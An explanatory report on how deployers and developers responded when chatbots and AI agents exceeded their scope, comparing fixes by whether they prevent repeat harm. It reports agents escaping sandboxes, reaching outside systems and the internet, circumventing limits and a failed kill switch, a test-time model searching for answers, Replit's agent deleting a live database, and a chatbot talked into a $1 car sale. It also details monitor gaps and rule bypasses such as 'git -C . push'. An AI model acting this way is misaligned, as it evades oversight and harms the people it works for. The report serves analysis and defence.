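# How companies responded after chatbots and AI agents exceeded their scope

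## What exceeding scope means and how to judge a fix

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Many current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to compose answers. An AI agent runs on the same kind of model but can also use a series of tools to complete a task, such as by running commands, querying a database, sending email or calling another company's service. Companies use chatbots to serve customers and agents to work on software and business records. Both kinds of system sometimes go beyond what the company meant them to do. Some companies have responded by switching the system off, while others have added a warning, repaid customers, limited what the system could access, or carried on as before.

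A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it, but an agent can delete a file or send a payment before anyone has read its output. An agent may also make one wrong decision and then make matters worse with further actions based on it, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warned in Kinza Yasar's *When AI agents go rogue* (TechTarget, 2026).

### Deployer, developer and scope

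The developer builds the AI system or the model inside it. The deployer puts the system into use for its customers or staff, whether or not it built the model. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, and its definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. It calls the other party a "provider", meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Under these definitions, a company that commissions a bot and launches it under its own brand can be both provider and deployer.

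The distinction matters for repairs because a developer can retrain the model, while a deployer that rents one usually cannot. But the deployer chooses which tools the system gets, which data it can read and what notices appear around its answers.

Scope is the set of tasks, statements and actions the deployer meant to limit the system to. A chatbot can exceed its scope by making a statement, as Air Canada's did when it offered a customer a refund that company policy ruled out. An agent can also do so by taking an action. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

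A system's scope is what it is meant to do, and its permissions may be far wider. An agent with a password that opens every table in a database can wreck one of them without breaking any technical rule, because nobody turned the intended limits into rules. Many of the fixes in later sections bring a system's permissions into line with its scope.

A deployer may also never have written down its system's scope. The AI Act's nearest term is "intended purpose", the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A shop that switches on a chatbot may have no such document, and after an incident people can reasonably disagree about whether the bot broke a limit or the shop never set one. A deployer also can't blame the user for every odd request. The Act recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that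 may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Product-safety specialists apply the same idea to a stool made for sitting, whose maker has to plan for people standing on it.

### Instructions and enforced boundaries

An instruction is a limit that someone states to the model in words, and it holds only if the model complies. Instructions usually go in the system prompt, a text that the deployer writes and the model receives before each conversation. It might include "Answer only questions about orders. Never promise a refund." The model processes these instructions as text, just as it does the customer's question. They make the model less likely to promise a refund, but no mechanism prevents it from doing so.

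Developers have tried to make models comply more reliably. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, describes models with an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's messages, and those outrank text returned by tools. It also describes refusal training, which it treats as necessary but insufficient because it makes a model more resistant to manipulation but not immune. Both measures make compliance more likely, but like any instruction, they still depend on the model to comply.

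An enforced boundary is a limit that holds even if the model ignores its instructions and the user notices nothing. Something other than the model must enforce it, which in practice means code, credentials or infrastructure.

Code can do it because a model never accesses a file or a database directly. The model produces a request, which an ordinary program carries out or refuses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents this arrangement for Claude Code, its agent for programmers. For each request, the program checks the "deny" rules, then the "ask" rules, which make it stop and consult the user, then the "allow" rules. The first matching rule applies, so a narrow "allow" rule cannot override a broad "deny" rule. A rule that denies a whole tool hides that tool from the model. Anthropic states that the program enforces these rules, not the model, and that written instructions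 affect what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

A credential is a password, key or token that gives its holder access. If the deployer gives the agent a key that can read customer orders but not delete them, the database will refuse a deletion whatever prompted the request. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, recommends that the system receiving requests decide whether to authorise each one, instead of leaving that decision to the model. Google gives app makers similar advice in Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*. "Excessive agency" means that a model has too much power over other systems. SC Media reports that it ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list of risks, behind prompt injection (text that slips unwanted commands to a model) and the disclosure of sensitive information.

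Infrastructure means the machines and networks an agent runs on. A deployer can run the agent on a computer with no internet access, or give it a copy of the data instead of the live records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that an agent cannot leak data through calls to outside services if it cannot make those calls.

Approval steps, which require a person to agree before an action goes ahead, are harder to classify. Course slides from UT Austin separate the question of what an agent can touch from the question of when it must ask, and every permission system has to answer both. The operating system enforces the limits on what the agent can touch, even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. When the agent asks, a human decides. The slides associate "prompt fatigue", the habit of clicking through requests without reading them, with this second part. So code may enforce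 the pause, but what happens next depends on whether the person is paying attention.

### The repeat test and four effects

After any incident, the deployer can point to something it changed. To judge that change, this report uses the repeat test, which asks whether the harm would still happen if the system attempted the same thing again and the user behaved as before. The test assumes that the model will repeat its error and the user will be just as inattentive, so a fix passes only if it adds something that stops the attempt from causing harm.

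Both assumptions are fair. A language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so a deployer cannot be sure that rewording the prompt will prevent another failure. Users asked the chatbot because they did not know the answer, so they are unlikely to spot a wrong one.

"The same thing" should mean the same result, such as a deleted table, rather than the same exact command, since a fix that blocks one command may let a near variant through. Retraining a model or improving its prompt may sharply reduce the number of bad answers and still fail the test, which starts from a bad answer that has already occurred. A deployer with thousands of conversations a day has good reason to care about the error rate as well.

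A company's response can affect the harm in four ways. It can prevent the act, as when a database blocks a deletion. Only prevention fully passes the repeat test.

A response may limit the damage without preventing the act. For example, a backup may restore most of the data, or a cap may stop the agent after ten deletions instead of ten thousand. OWASP lists such measures separately from preventive ones and cautions that they will not prevent excessive agency.

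The deployer may repay the loss. The customer eventually gets the money back, but only if they notice the problem, complain and can show what the chatbot said. Because the deployer then bears the cost, it has a reason to look for a better fix, but repayment doesn't change the chatbot's next answer.

A company may also leave the user to catch the error, either by adding a disclaimer that answers may be wrong or by changing nothing.

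One response can have several of these effects. A temporary shutdown prevents the act only until the system returns, if it returns unchanged. An approval step prevents the act when the reviewer refuses it, but it relies on a person to catch the error, and a tired reviewer may miss it. A disclaimer may reduce the total loss by leading a few customers to check, but everyone else bears the error as before. It is therefore more accurate to judge how much of each effect a response has than to assign it to one category.

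### The precedent in safety engineering

Safety engineers ranked protective measures in a similar way well before language models existed. In CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets out five kinds of action against a workplace hazard, in order of preference:

1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical.
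2. Substitution replaces it with something safer, such as plant-based inks in place of solvent-based ones.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from the worker.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or rest breaks.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last.

The ranking is based on how much human effort each measure needs. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls work "without significant human interaction", according to the CDC, while training and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Among engineering controls, the CDC prefers those that need minimal user action and that users cannot modify. This preference resembles the half of the repeat test that concerns the user.

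Product safety has a shorter version. *Guidance on the Application of Human Factors to Consumer Products* (Poston, 2020), prepared for staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission and for Health Canada, gives the traditional order: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Poston explains that safety built into the product is likely to last, whereas even a good guard can fail or users can get round it, and users may not follow information. He adds that information should not replace a safer design.

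Together, the two orders give four kinds of fix: eliminate, guard, instruct and warn. Switching off an AI system or taking away one of its tools is elimination, and a permission check or a restricted key is a guard. A line in the system prompt is an instruction, though it is given to a model rather than to the worker the safety engineer had in mind. A disclaimer is a warning. Instructions and warnings work only if whoever receives them acts on them.

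Poston's document is staff guidance and binds nobody, but the principle about warnings carries weight elsewhere. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* reports on US cases in which a warning alone did not protect the manufacturer, including one over a tyre whose prominent warning the injured man had seen. Ausness's *When Warnings Alone Won't Do* explains that the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American liability law, treats an adequate warning as one factor among others in judging a design. These sources concern physical products, but the EU's AI Act applies the same order of priority to AI. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers of high-risk systems must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, apply mitigation and control measures to the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information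 and, where appropriate, training. An ordinary shop chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so companies in most of the chatbot cases here could use these rules as a model but would not be bound by them.

### Where the comparison with software is weak

The hierarchy has critics even within the safety field. *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”* (*In Compliance Magazine*) calls it "simplistic and obvious" and notes that plaintiffs' experts use it in court to argue that a maker should have chosen a safer design. The CDC acknowledges that elimination and substitution can be the hardest measures to add to an existing process and are easiest at the design stage, which a deployer responding to an incident has already passed.

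Unlike a steel cover over a blade, which blocks a hand from every side, a software check blocks only the routes that its author thought of. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in rules that match the text of a command. A rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code, can miss the same upload when the command reads "git -C . push". Anthropic writes that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and points users who need a firmer limit to sandboxing, which restricts files and network access whatever the command looks like. The University of Vermont similarly notes in its staff guide that Claude Code can reach files through its built-in file tools or the command line, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other.

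Another difference from industrial machinery is that an agent pursuing a goal may work around its guards. TechTarget describes how OpenAI's models, while attempting a cybersecurity challenge, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an internet connection that its testers had not intended to leave open and searched for the answers online. The CDC wants controls that *users* cannot interfere with, but an agent is itself the hazard and may interfere with its own controls. The phrase "enforced boundary" therefore identifies the kind of limit and does not guarantee that an agent cannot get past it.

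Statements are harder to limit than actions. Code can compare a request to delete a table with a list of permitted requests, but it cannot easily tell whether a freely worded sentence about refunds agrees with the refund policy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes monitors that run beside an agent and veto actions that break fixed rules. The monitor can be a rule-based checker or a second, smaller model. A rule-based checker can enforce a boundary. A second model may catch many errors, but it can also be wrong, and no further check would catch its mistakes. A deployer that wants a firm limit on what its chatbot tells people mostly has to prevent the model from choosing the wording.

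An employer can train its workers and check that they wear their respirators, but a shop has no similar control over its customers. This suggests that warnings will be less effective under a chat window than in a factory.

### An invented example: a shop's refund bot

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop's bot answers 10,000 refund questions a month and misstates the policy in 1% of them, so 100 customers get a wrong answer. Fifty of them act on it and lose $40 each, a total of $2,000 a month.

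| Response | Loss left with customers each month | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $2,000 | Fails |
| Disclaimer; one in five of the 50 checks | $1,600 | Fails |
| Better prompt that halves the error rate | $1,000 | Fails |
| Refunds; 60% of the 50 claim | $800 | Fails |
| Disclaimer and refunds together | $640 | Fails |
| Code fetches the answer from the policy text | None, if the text is right | Passes |
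| Bot switched off | None from the bot | Passes |

The disclaimer helps the ten customers who check but not the other 40. Refunds alone help more customers: 30 people claim and the shop pays out $1,200. The other 20 never ask, perhaps because they never learn that the answer was wrong, and lose $800 in total. With both measures and the same share of people claiming, 24 of the 40 get their money back, the other 16 lose $640 in total, and the same thing happens again the next month.

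The repeat test doesn't account for how often wrong answers occur. The better prompt saves customers $1,000, compared with $400 for the disclaimer, but it fails the test because each remaining wrong answer does as much harm as before.

When code fetches the answer, software recognises a refund question and prints the relevant paragraph of the policy word for word, so the model cannot misstate it. This removes the error as long as the paragraph is right. But if the shop changes its policy and forgets to update the text, all 10,000 people who ask get the wrong answer, instead of 100 of them. If the software does not recognise an oddly phrased question, that question may also go back to the model, which brings back the problem of the second path.

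Switching the bot off removes its errors but sends 10,000 questions to the staff. At four minutes each, that is about 667 hours of work a month to spare customers a $2,000 loss. The staff will make mistakes too. The CDC advises comparing the new risks with the old ones when making a substitution. If the shop's employees also misstated the policy one time in a hundred, and customers relied on them to the same extent, they would still lose $2,000.

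## How often companies apologise, pay, fix or stop

Researchers have roughly counted how often companies choose each of these responses, using public lists of AI failures that volunteers and researchers compile mainly from news reports. *What Comes After Harm* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) counts the responses in one such list, the AIAAIC repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

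Three researchers read the summaries of all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 and noted what happened after each incident. By their reading, 671 incidents led to something tangible, such as a refund, a redesign, a staffing change or an investigation with consequences. The rest led only to statements or to nothing. The researchers sorted the actions from a random 200 of the 671 into ten categories. They then checked 20 more incidents and found no new category.

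OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, did the counting. For each incident, it first listed who had done what, using the repository's summary and the linked articles. It then decided whether each of the ten categories was present, named who had taken the action and copied out the evidence. Its instructions were not to infer anything the text did not state.

To test the model, human coders labelled 200 incidents, 20 for each category. The model agreed with them on whether an action had occurred in 87% of cases. It scored 79% on who had taken the action, with half marks for partly correct answers. With only 20 cases per category, each case is worth five percentage points, so the model's 80% for compensation means it got four wrong.

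The test also used equal numbers of incidents with and without each action, whereas the model found compensation in only about one incident in 16. A few false positives can distort the total for such a rare action. If the model wrongly flagged compensation in 2% of the incidents that had none, about 20 of the 65 cases it counted would be wrong. The counts can therefore distinguish an action taken in half of incidents from one taken in a tenth, but they cannot show that removals were more common than design changes.

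### Companies spoke far more often than they acted

The table gives Xiao and colleagues' counts for seven of the ten categories. The other three (public outcry, lawsuits, and penalties such as fines) come mostly from people outside the company.

| Response | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Incidents where an AI company did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% | 489 |
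| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% | 72 |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% | 97 |
| Design change | 112 | 10.6% | 109 |
| Change of law or company policy | 79 | 7.5% | 29 |
| Compensation | 65 | 6.1% | 53 |
| Discontinuation | 47 | 4.4% | 39 |

AI companies made statements in 489 incidents. That is about four and a half times the number in which they changed a design, nine times the number in which they paid anyone, and more than 12 times the number in which they discontinued a product or feature. All other company responses in the table total 399, even if incidents that appear in several rows are counted each time.

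In the study, "AI companies" are firms that develop, deploy or sell the system. An organisation that caused harm by using someone else's system could instead be classed as an "end-user", so the study gives no separate figure for deployers.

Part of the gap arises because a company can issue a statement in a day, while a redesign may take months, and by then reporters may have stopped covering the incident. Some statements are also denials, which may be correct. After a crash involving its driver-assistance system, Tesla published vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. If Tesla was right, the software may not have needed repair. But Xiao and colleagues found that in many cases the statement was the only public response.

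### One category can hold both firm and soft fixes

Readers cannot tell from the category names whether a change would pass the repeat test. To reduce gender bias, for example, LinkedIn used more varied name data to revise an algorithm that predicted names. Xiao and colleagues count this as a design change. It should make the error rarer but would still fail the test.

Synthesia, which makes AI-generated videos, responded to a defamatory incident by limiting content creation to verified business customers and banning topics such as politics and race. The study classifies this response as policy. But if Synthesia's software checks the account before making a video, the software enforces the limit on who can use the tool.

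Removals vary just as much. Tesla removed a capability when it recalled about 50,000 vehicles and withdrew a driving mode called "Assertive". Other removals delete one piece of content but leave the system able to produce it again. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The false claims were removed but returned three days later.

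The payments also vary, and some are unlike a shop refunding a customer whom its chatbot misled. A Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 over its autocomplete suggestions, and a background-check company and its subsidiary provided $10.5 million in relief to people affected by inaccurate reports.

### A count based on news articles

*When AI Fails, What Works* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a larger body of text, 9,705 news articles from AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, extracted every mitigation action that an article explicitly mentioned, meaning a step to reduce the harm or take responsibility for it. It found at least one in about 6,900 articles, or 71%.

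The 71% is a share of articles, not incidents, so an incident that ten newspapers covered can count ten times. It also counts actions by courts and regulators, not only companies, and the researchers defined mitigation loosely. In one of their examples, the model extracted nine actions from an article about disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app. They included the removal of more than 50 user channels, an apology, and YouTube's assurance that thousands of people would be working to flag content.

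Popchanovska and colleagues started with a taxonomy by a group at MIT, which had gathered measures from 13 existing frameworks. These frameworks mostly describe what organisations ought to do, and much of what the news articles reported organisations doing under pressure did not fit the taxonomy. They therefore added nine labels to the original 23, seven of them in four new categories.

Two of the new categories bear directly on how deployers respond:

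- **Corrective and Restrictive Actions** covers withdrawing a model, disabling a feature, or pausing its use in a particular region or situation. This is close to what safety engineers call elimination. But the category also takes in promises not to use AI for certain tasks, which nothing enforces.
- **Avoidance and Denial** covers organisations that reject responsibility, deny that harm occurred or refuse a request to remove content. The researchers describe it as a way of limiting liability and not of correcting the harm, so some of the "mitigation" in their data mitigated nothing.

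The other two cover legal and regulatory enforcement, and financial measures such as compensation, sanctions and bans on selling to certain buyers.

The paper's headline figure is a 67% increase in the taxonomy's coverage, which is the 9,629 uses of new labels divided by the 14,365 uses of old ones. New labels account for 40% of all 23,994 label assignments, and the list grew by 39%, from 23 labels to 32. None of these percentages measures how many more articles the longer list can describe, because one article could receive up to five labels, both old and new. The 9,629 uses also include court orders, fines and denials as well as shutdowns, so they do not show how often a company restricted its system.

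The researchers checked 300 classified texts by hand and found that rewording the prompt changed each category's share by 1% to 3%. The results were consistent across wordings, but the model could have made the same mistakes each time. The researchers report no accuracy score to compare with the 87% in the earlier study.

### What press reports cannot show

Both studies cover AI harms of every kind, including deepfakes, facial recognition and self-driving cars, so these percentages are not rates for chatbots and agents that exceeded their scope. The entries that Xiao and colleagues used also end in 2024, before Replit's agent deleted the live database.

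If a company narrows its agent's permissions without telling a journalist, neither study would count that fix. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that undisclosed internal changes may lead them to underestimate remedies. A researcher or model that records promises as actions will overestimate them. The two studies also differ on Air Canada, which promised to update its chatbot according to one and suspended the chatbot according to the other.

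When a company announces a technical change, outsiders can rarely tell whether it works. Monitoring is one example. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that only nine of 78 sources proposing a monitoring method or tool had evaluated it in live use.

### Why organisations give up a system

Discontinuation was the rarest response in the 1,060 incidents. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines how it happens through 40 campaigns against algorithms, most of them not chatbots, used in policing, welfare, hiring, education and other fields. In 24 cases, an organisation abandoned the system in at least one of the places that used it. The researchers chose cases with enough public documentation to reconstruct, so 24 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often such campaigns succeed.

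The campaigns tended to go through the same stages, though not always in the same order. People discovered the system or the harm it did, gathered evidence and publicised it. The system's owner then argued with critics, decided whether to fix or drop the system, and dealt, or failed to deal, with the consequences.

Publicity often prompted a response. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted the risk of child maltreatment. It decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press reported on the tool. Zoom did not answer complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin until one tweet went viral. It then spoke to the tweet's author in a private call, so other users could not know what it had promised.

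Some owners denied the problem, then retracted the denial. When a user published harmful advice from Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, an executive at the association accused her of lying, but retracted the accusation after other users objected.

Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice, and few explained why. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholder pressure or financial forecasts played a part in some decisions, but they could not confirm this from public documents. When courts or regulators forced the decision, it took much longer, often years. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts before settling.

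Most owners who switched a system off neither reconsidered its past decisions nor paid the people it had harmed. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had cut, but hundreds of others in the same position received nothing.

The link between publicity and response also affects the two larger studies, because press coverage both brings incidents into repositories and pushes companies to respond. Companies may therefore respond less often to unreported harms than the repository figures suggest.

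### Counts of agent incidents

Two counts from 2026 focus on agents. Wang and colleagues found 695 incidents in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, using a broad definition of "agent". In 453 of the incidents a person took part at every step, as in an ordinary chat, and in the other 242 the system acted more independently. They also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the set.

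The most common of their 12 kinds of failure was the "boundary violation" (261 incidents), in which the system did more than the user understood they had asked for. This differs slightly from exceeding scope, which depends on what the deployer intended. In one boundary violation, an image generator lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph.

Wang and colleagues classed 42 incidents as having "no effective repair", meaning that the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a proper remedy. The coders applied the label only where a news report supported it, so the other 653 incidents did not necessarily end well. Neither repository records whether an approval step existed, whether anyone could undo the outcome or who bore the loss, all of which are needed to judge a deployer's response.

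The incident reports offer some qualitative evidence. Wang and colleagues found that in cases where anyone could limit a misbehaving system, the control usually affected the whole capability. Figma, a design-software company, disabled a feature that kept reproducing Apple's weather app, and Microsoft capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot. Each company restricted its product for all users because it had no narrower control.

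*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records, covering security demonstrations and vulnerabilities as well as actual harm. In 92 of them an AI system failed without any attacker, and 87 of those failures harmed someone. Unlike the general repositories, the registry has fields for what safeguards existed, whether the system got past them and what the company did to remedy the problem. But for 390 of the 487 records the sources do not show how the safeguards performed, so the researchers left safeguard performance out of their statistics.

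Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they disclose. They also note that people seldom report cases in which controls worked. The registry is therefore more useful as a list of cases to investigate than as a measure of how companies respond.

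## Switching the system off, for good or for a time

Discontinuation was the rarest company response in the AIAAIC repository, at 4.4% of incidents, but it is the easiest to judge, because a system cannot repeat its failure while it is switched off. Many companies that switch a system off intend to restart it, however, and whether the failure recurs then depends on what they changed in the meantime.

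### What the company has to decide

A shutdown can cover a whole system or only part of it. A deployer can remove a chatbot from its website, or disable only the language model that composes answers and keep a scripted chat that gives fixed replies and passes harder questions to staff. An agent's deployer may withdraw a single feature or tool. A developer can also stop a training run, bar its own staff from using a new model or cancel a release.

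A shop that rents its chatbot can take it off its own website, but only the vendor can remove it from every other shop that uses it. In the cases below, the companies themselves decided to switch the system off, and they decided when it could return.

A company may need a replacement for the system, such as staff or an older version of the software. Without one, the errors stop, but the people who relied on the system lose the service.

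Finally, the company has to decide what must be true before the system comes back. "Once it has refused 500 test requests for a discount" is a stronger condition than "once we have fixed it", because somebody can run the test and count the failures, while the company can declare a fix at any time. The refund bot at the invented shop from earlier costs customers $2,000 a month, so switching it off for two weeks saves them about $1,000. If the shop spends those two weeks writing code that fetches the answer from the policy text, customers save up to $2,000 every month after that. If it changes nothing, the losses resume as soon as the bot is back on.

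### Three chatbots that companies withdrew

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa at the end of May 2023, after an activist published weight-loss advice that the bot had given her. Researchers had designed Tessa to deliver a prevention course with prewritten answers. Cass, the company that ran the bot, later added a generative feature. NEDA said it had not known about the change, and Cass said its contract allowed it.

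NEDA took down the whole programme "until further notice" and promised an investigation. It could have asked for the scripted version back, but Cass operated the software, and after finding one unexpected change NEDA had little reason to trust that there were no others. Tessa does not appear to have returned, though Cass went on offering its chatbot to other organisations. NEDA was closing its staffed helpline in the same week, so users lost both services within days.

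In December 2023, a prankster on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, told its chatbot to agree with whatever he said, then offered $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV. The bot accepted and called the offer legally binding. The dealership did not sell him the car, and it removed the bot from its site. Fullpath, which sells marketing software to car dealers, had built the bot on OpenAI's ChatGPT and kept it running for other dealers. It is unclear whether the Watsonville dealership later put a chatbot back.

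Nobody lost money in Watsonville, so removing the bot was an easy precaution. But it protected only one website, and many dealers used the product that had the weakness. A change by Fullpath would have reached all of them.

The parcel company DPD switched off only part of its customer chat. In January 2024 a British customer who had failed to get help with a missing parcel started testing what DPD's chatbot would say. It swore at him and wrote a poem about its own uselessness. DPD blamed an error that followed a system update, and said it had immediately disabled the AI element of the chat and was updating it. Customers could still reach DPD's staff. The company did not name a supplier, so outsiders could not tell whether other firms used the same software. DPD implied that the AI element would come back but gave no date or conditions.

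DPD could switch off the generative part alone because it was separate from the rest of its customer service. Wang and colleagues seldom found such a narrow control. New York City eventually shut down its chatbot for business owners altogether.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work after agents reached systems outside their scope. Most of these agents were used in research and testing, not customer service. The two companies could therefore switch off things a shop doesn't control, and they published more about their conditions for restarting than NEDA, DPD or the dealership did.

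| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of a model for very long tasks | Not stated; limited use resumed some weeks before 20 July | New tests, further training, monitoring of whole sessions |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened research environments, wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Smaller trial runs, new safety and security requirements |
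| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Break-out tests by AI agents, repairs, no internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Released a different version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for results its trainers want. The model acts during this stage, sometimes with real tools, so it can exceed its scope before any customer uses it.

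OpenAI built a model to work unattended for hours or days. During limited use by staff, it repeatedly worked around technical limits, once to publish results on a public website. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long sessions and trained it to do better.

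The main addition was a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. If it detects signs that the model is getting round a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user is therefore asked for approval only if the monitor detects the problem.

Before restoring access, OpenAI ran something close to the repeat test. It added the new safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It also noted that the model might not attempt the same action on a second run, so a replay in which nothing goes wrong does not prove that a safeguard would have worked. One of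 the missed actions would have ended every process the model was able to stop, had the command not timed out. It is hard to see that as low severity unless OpenAI counted only the harm that occurred.

Still, OpenAI restored access only to a limited group and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It quickly closed the public posting, but the pause could not undo the publication because other people had already seen the posting and built on it.

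**The two-week pause.** OpenAI's next stoppage came straight after the July intrusion into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed more changes first.

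OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It would delay the largest planned run for longer, until smaller runs had given more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. The company now required stronger isolation for any program a model writes and cut higher-risk work off from the internet.

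OpenAI also set a rule for future stops. When its monitoring flags a probable breach of a critical boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good default because uncertainty leads to a stop. But OpenAI also allowed itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an agent could have about an hour before being paused.

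The Hugging Face intrusion was one reason for the pause, but OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules that OpenAI wrote and applied itself, required it to slow down in that case. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company informed the US administration voluntarily.

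OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The evidence it published included a test based on the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and planted a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra behaved much better under test conditions, but the test doesn't show what would stop it if it did try.

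**The September incident.** On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot on the internet despite restrictions on its network access. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 described OpenAI's report in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The agent escaped even though OpenAI's training already penalised attempts to do so. The August measures had thus made detection fast but had not closed every route out. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) added that the kill switch, the mechanism for stopping the model, had failed.

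OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause applied to internal work, while ChatGPT and the service through which other companies rent OpenAI's models ran as normal. The company closed the gap at two separate layers. It also decided to abandon the affected training run permanently and start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task.

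The work before the second restart was more demanding than in August because OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company admitted that weaknesses let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October. It reported that it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a difficult route exists.

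Testing by attack can find particular holes, but it cannot show that none remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI also barred the models from the internet. This change did not depend on finding every hole, and it comes closest to an enforced boundary of the changes OpenAI made before a restart.

**OpenAI's Control Room.** OpenAI has since changed how it stops research jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes a central service that gives each job an identifier. Before a model produces any output, the software running it must request permission from Control Room, which denies the request if anyone has stopped the job. A separate monitoring model can also order a stop. The job ends within 35 seconds of the decision. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions.

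This is stronger than the August arrangement in two ways. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, every request to the models fails until the service returns. OpenAI had applied this rule to its frontier research and was about to extend it to the rest. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe to run. But the 35 seconds start only once a person or the monitor decides to intervene. An agent that nobody suspects keeps its permission, and a job that someone launches outside the system runs without permission. OpenAI says it checks continually for such jobs.

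### Shelving a release

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished update to the model it had begun releasing in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Customers kept the existing version. Stopping a system is least disruptive at this stage, because no customer yet depends on it.

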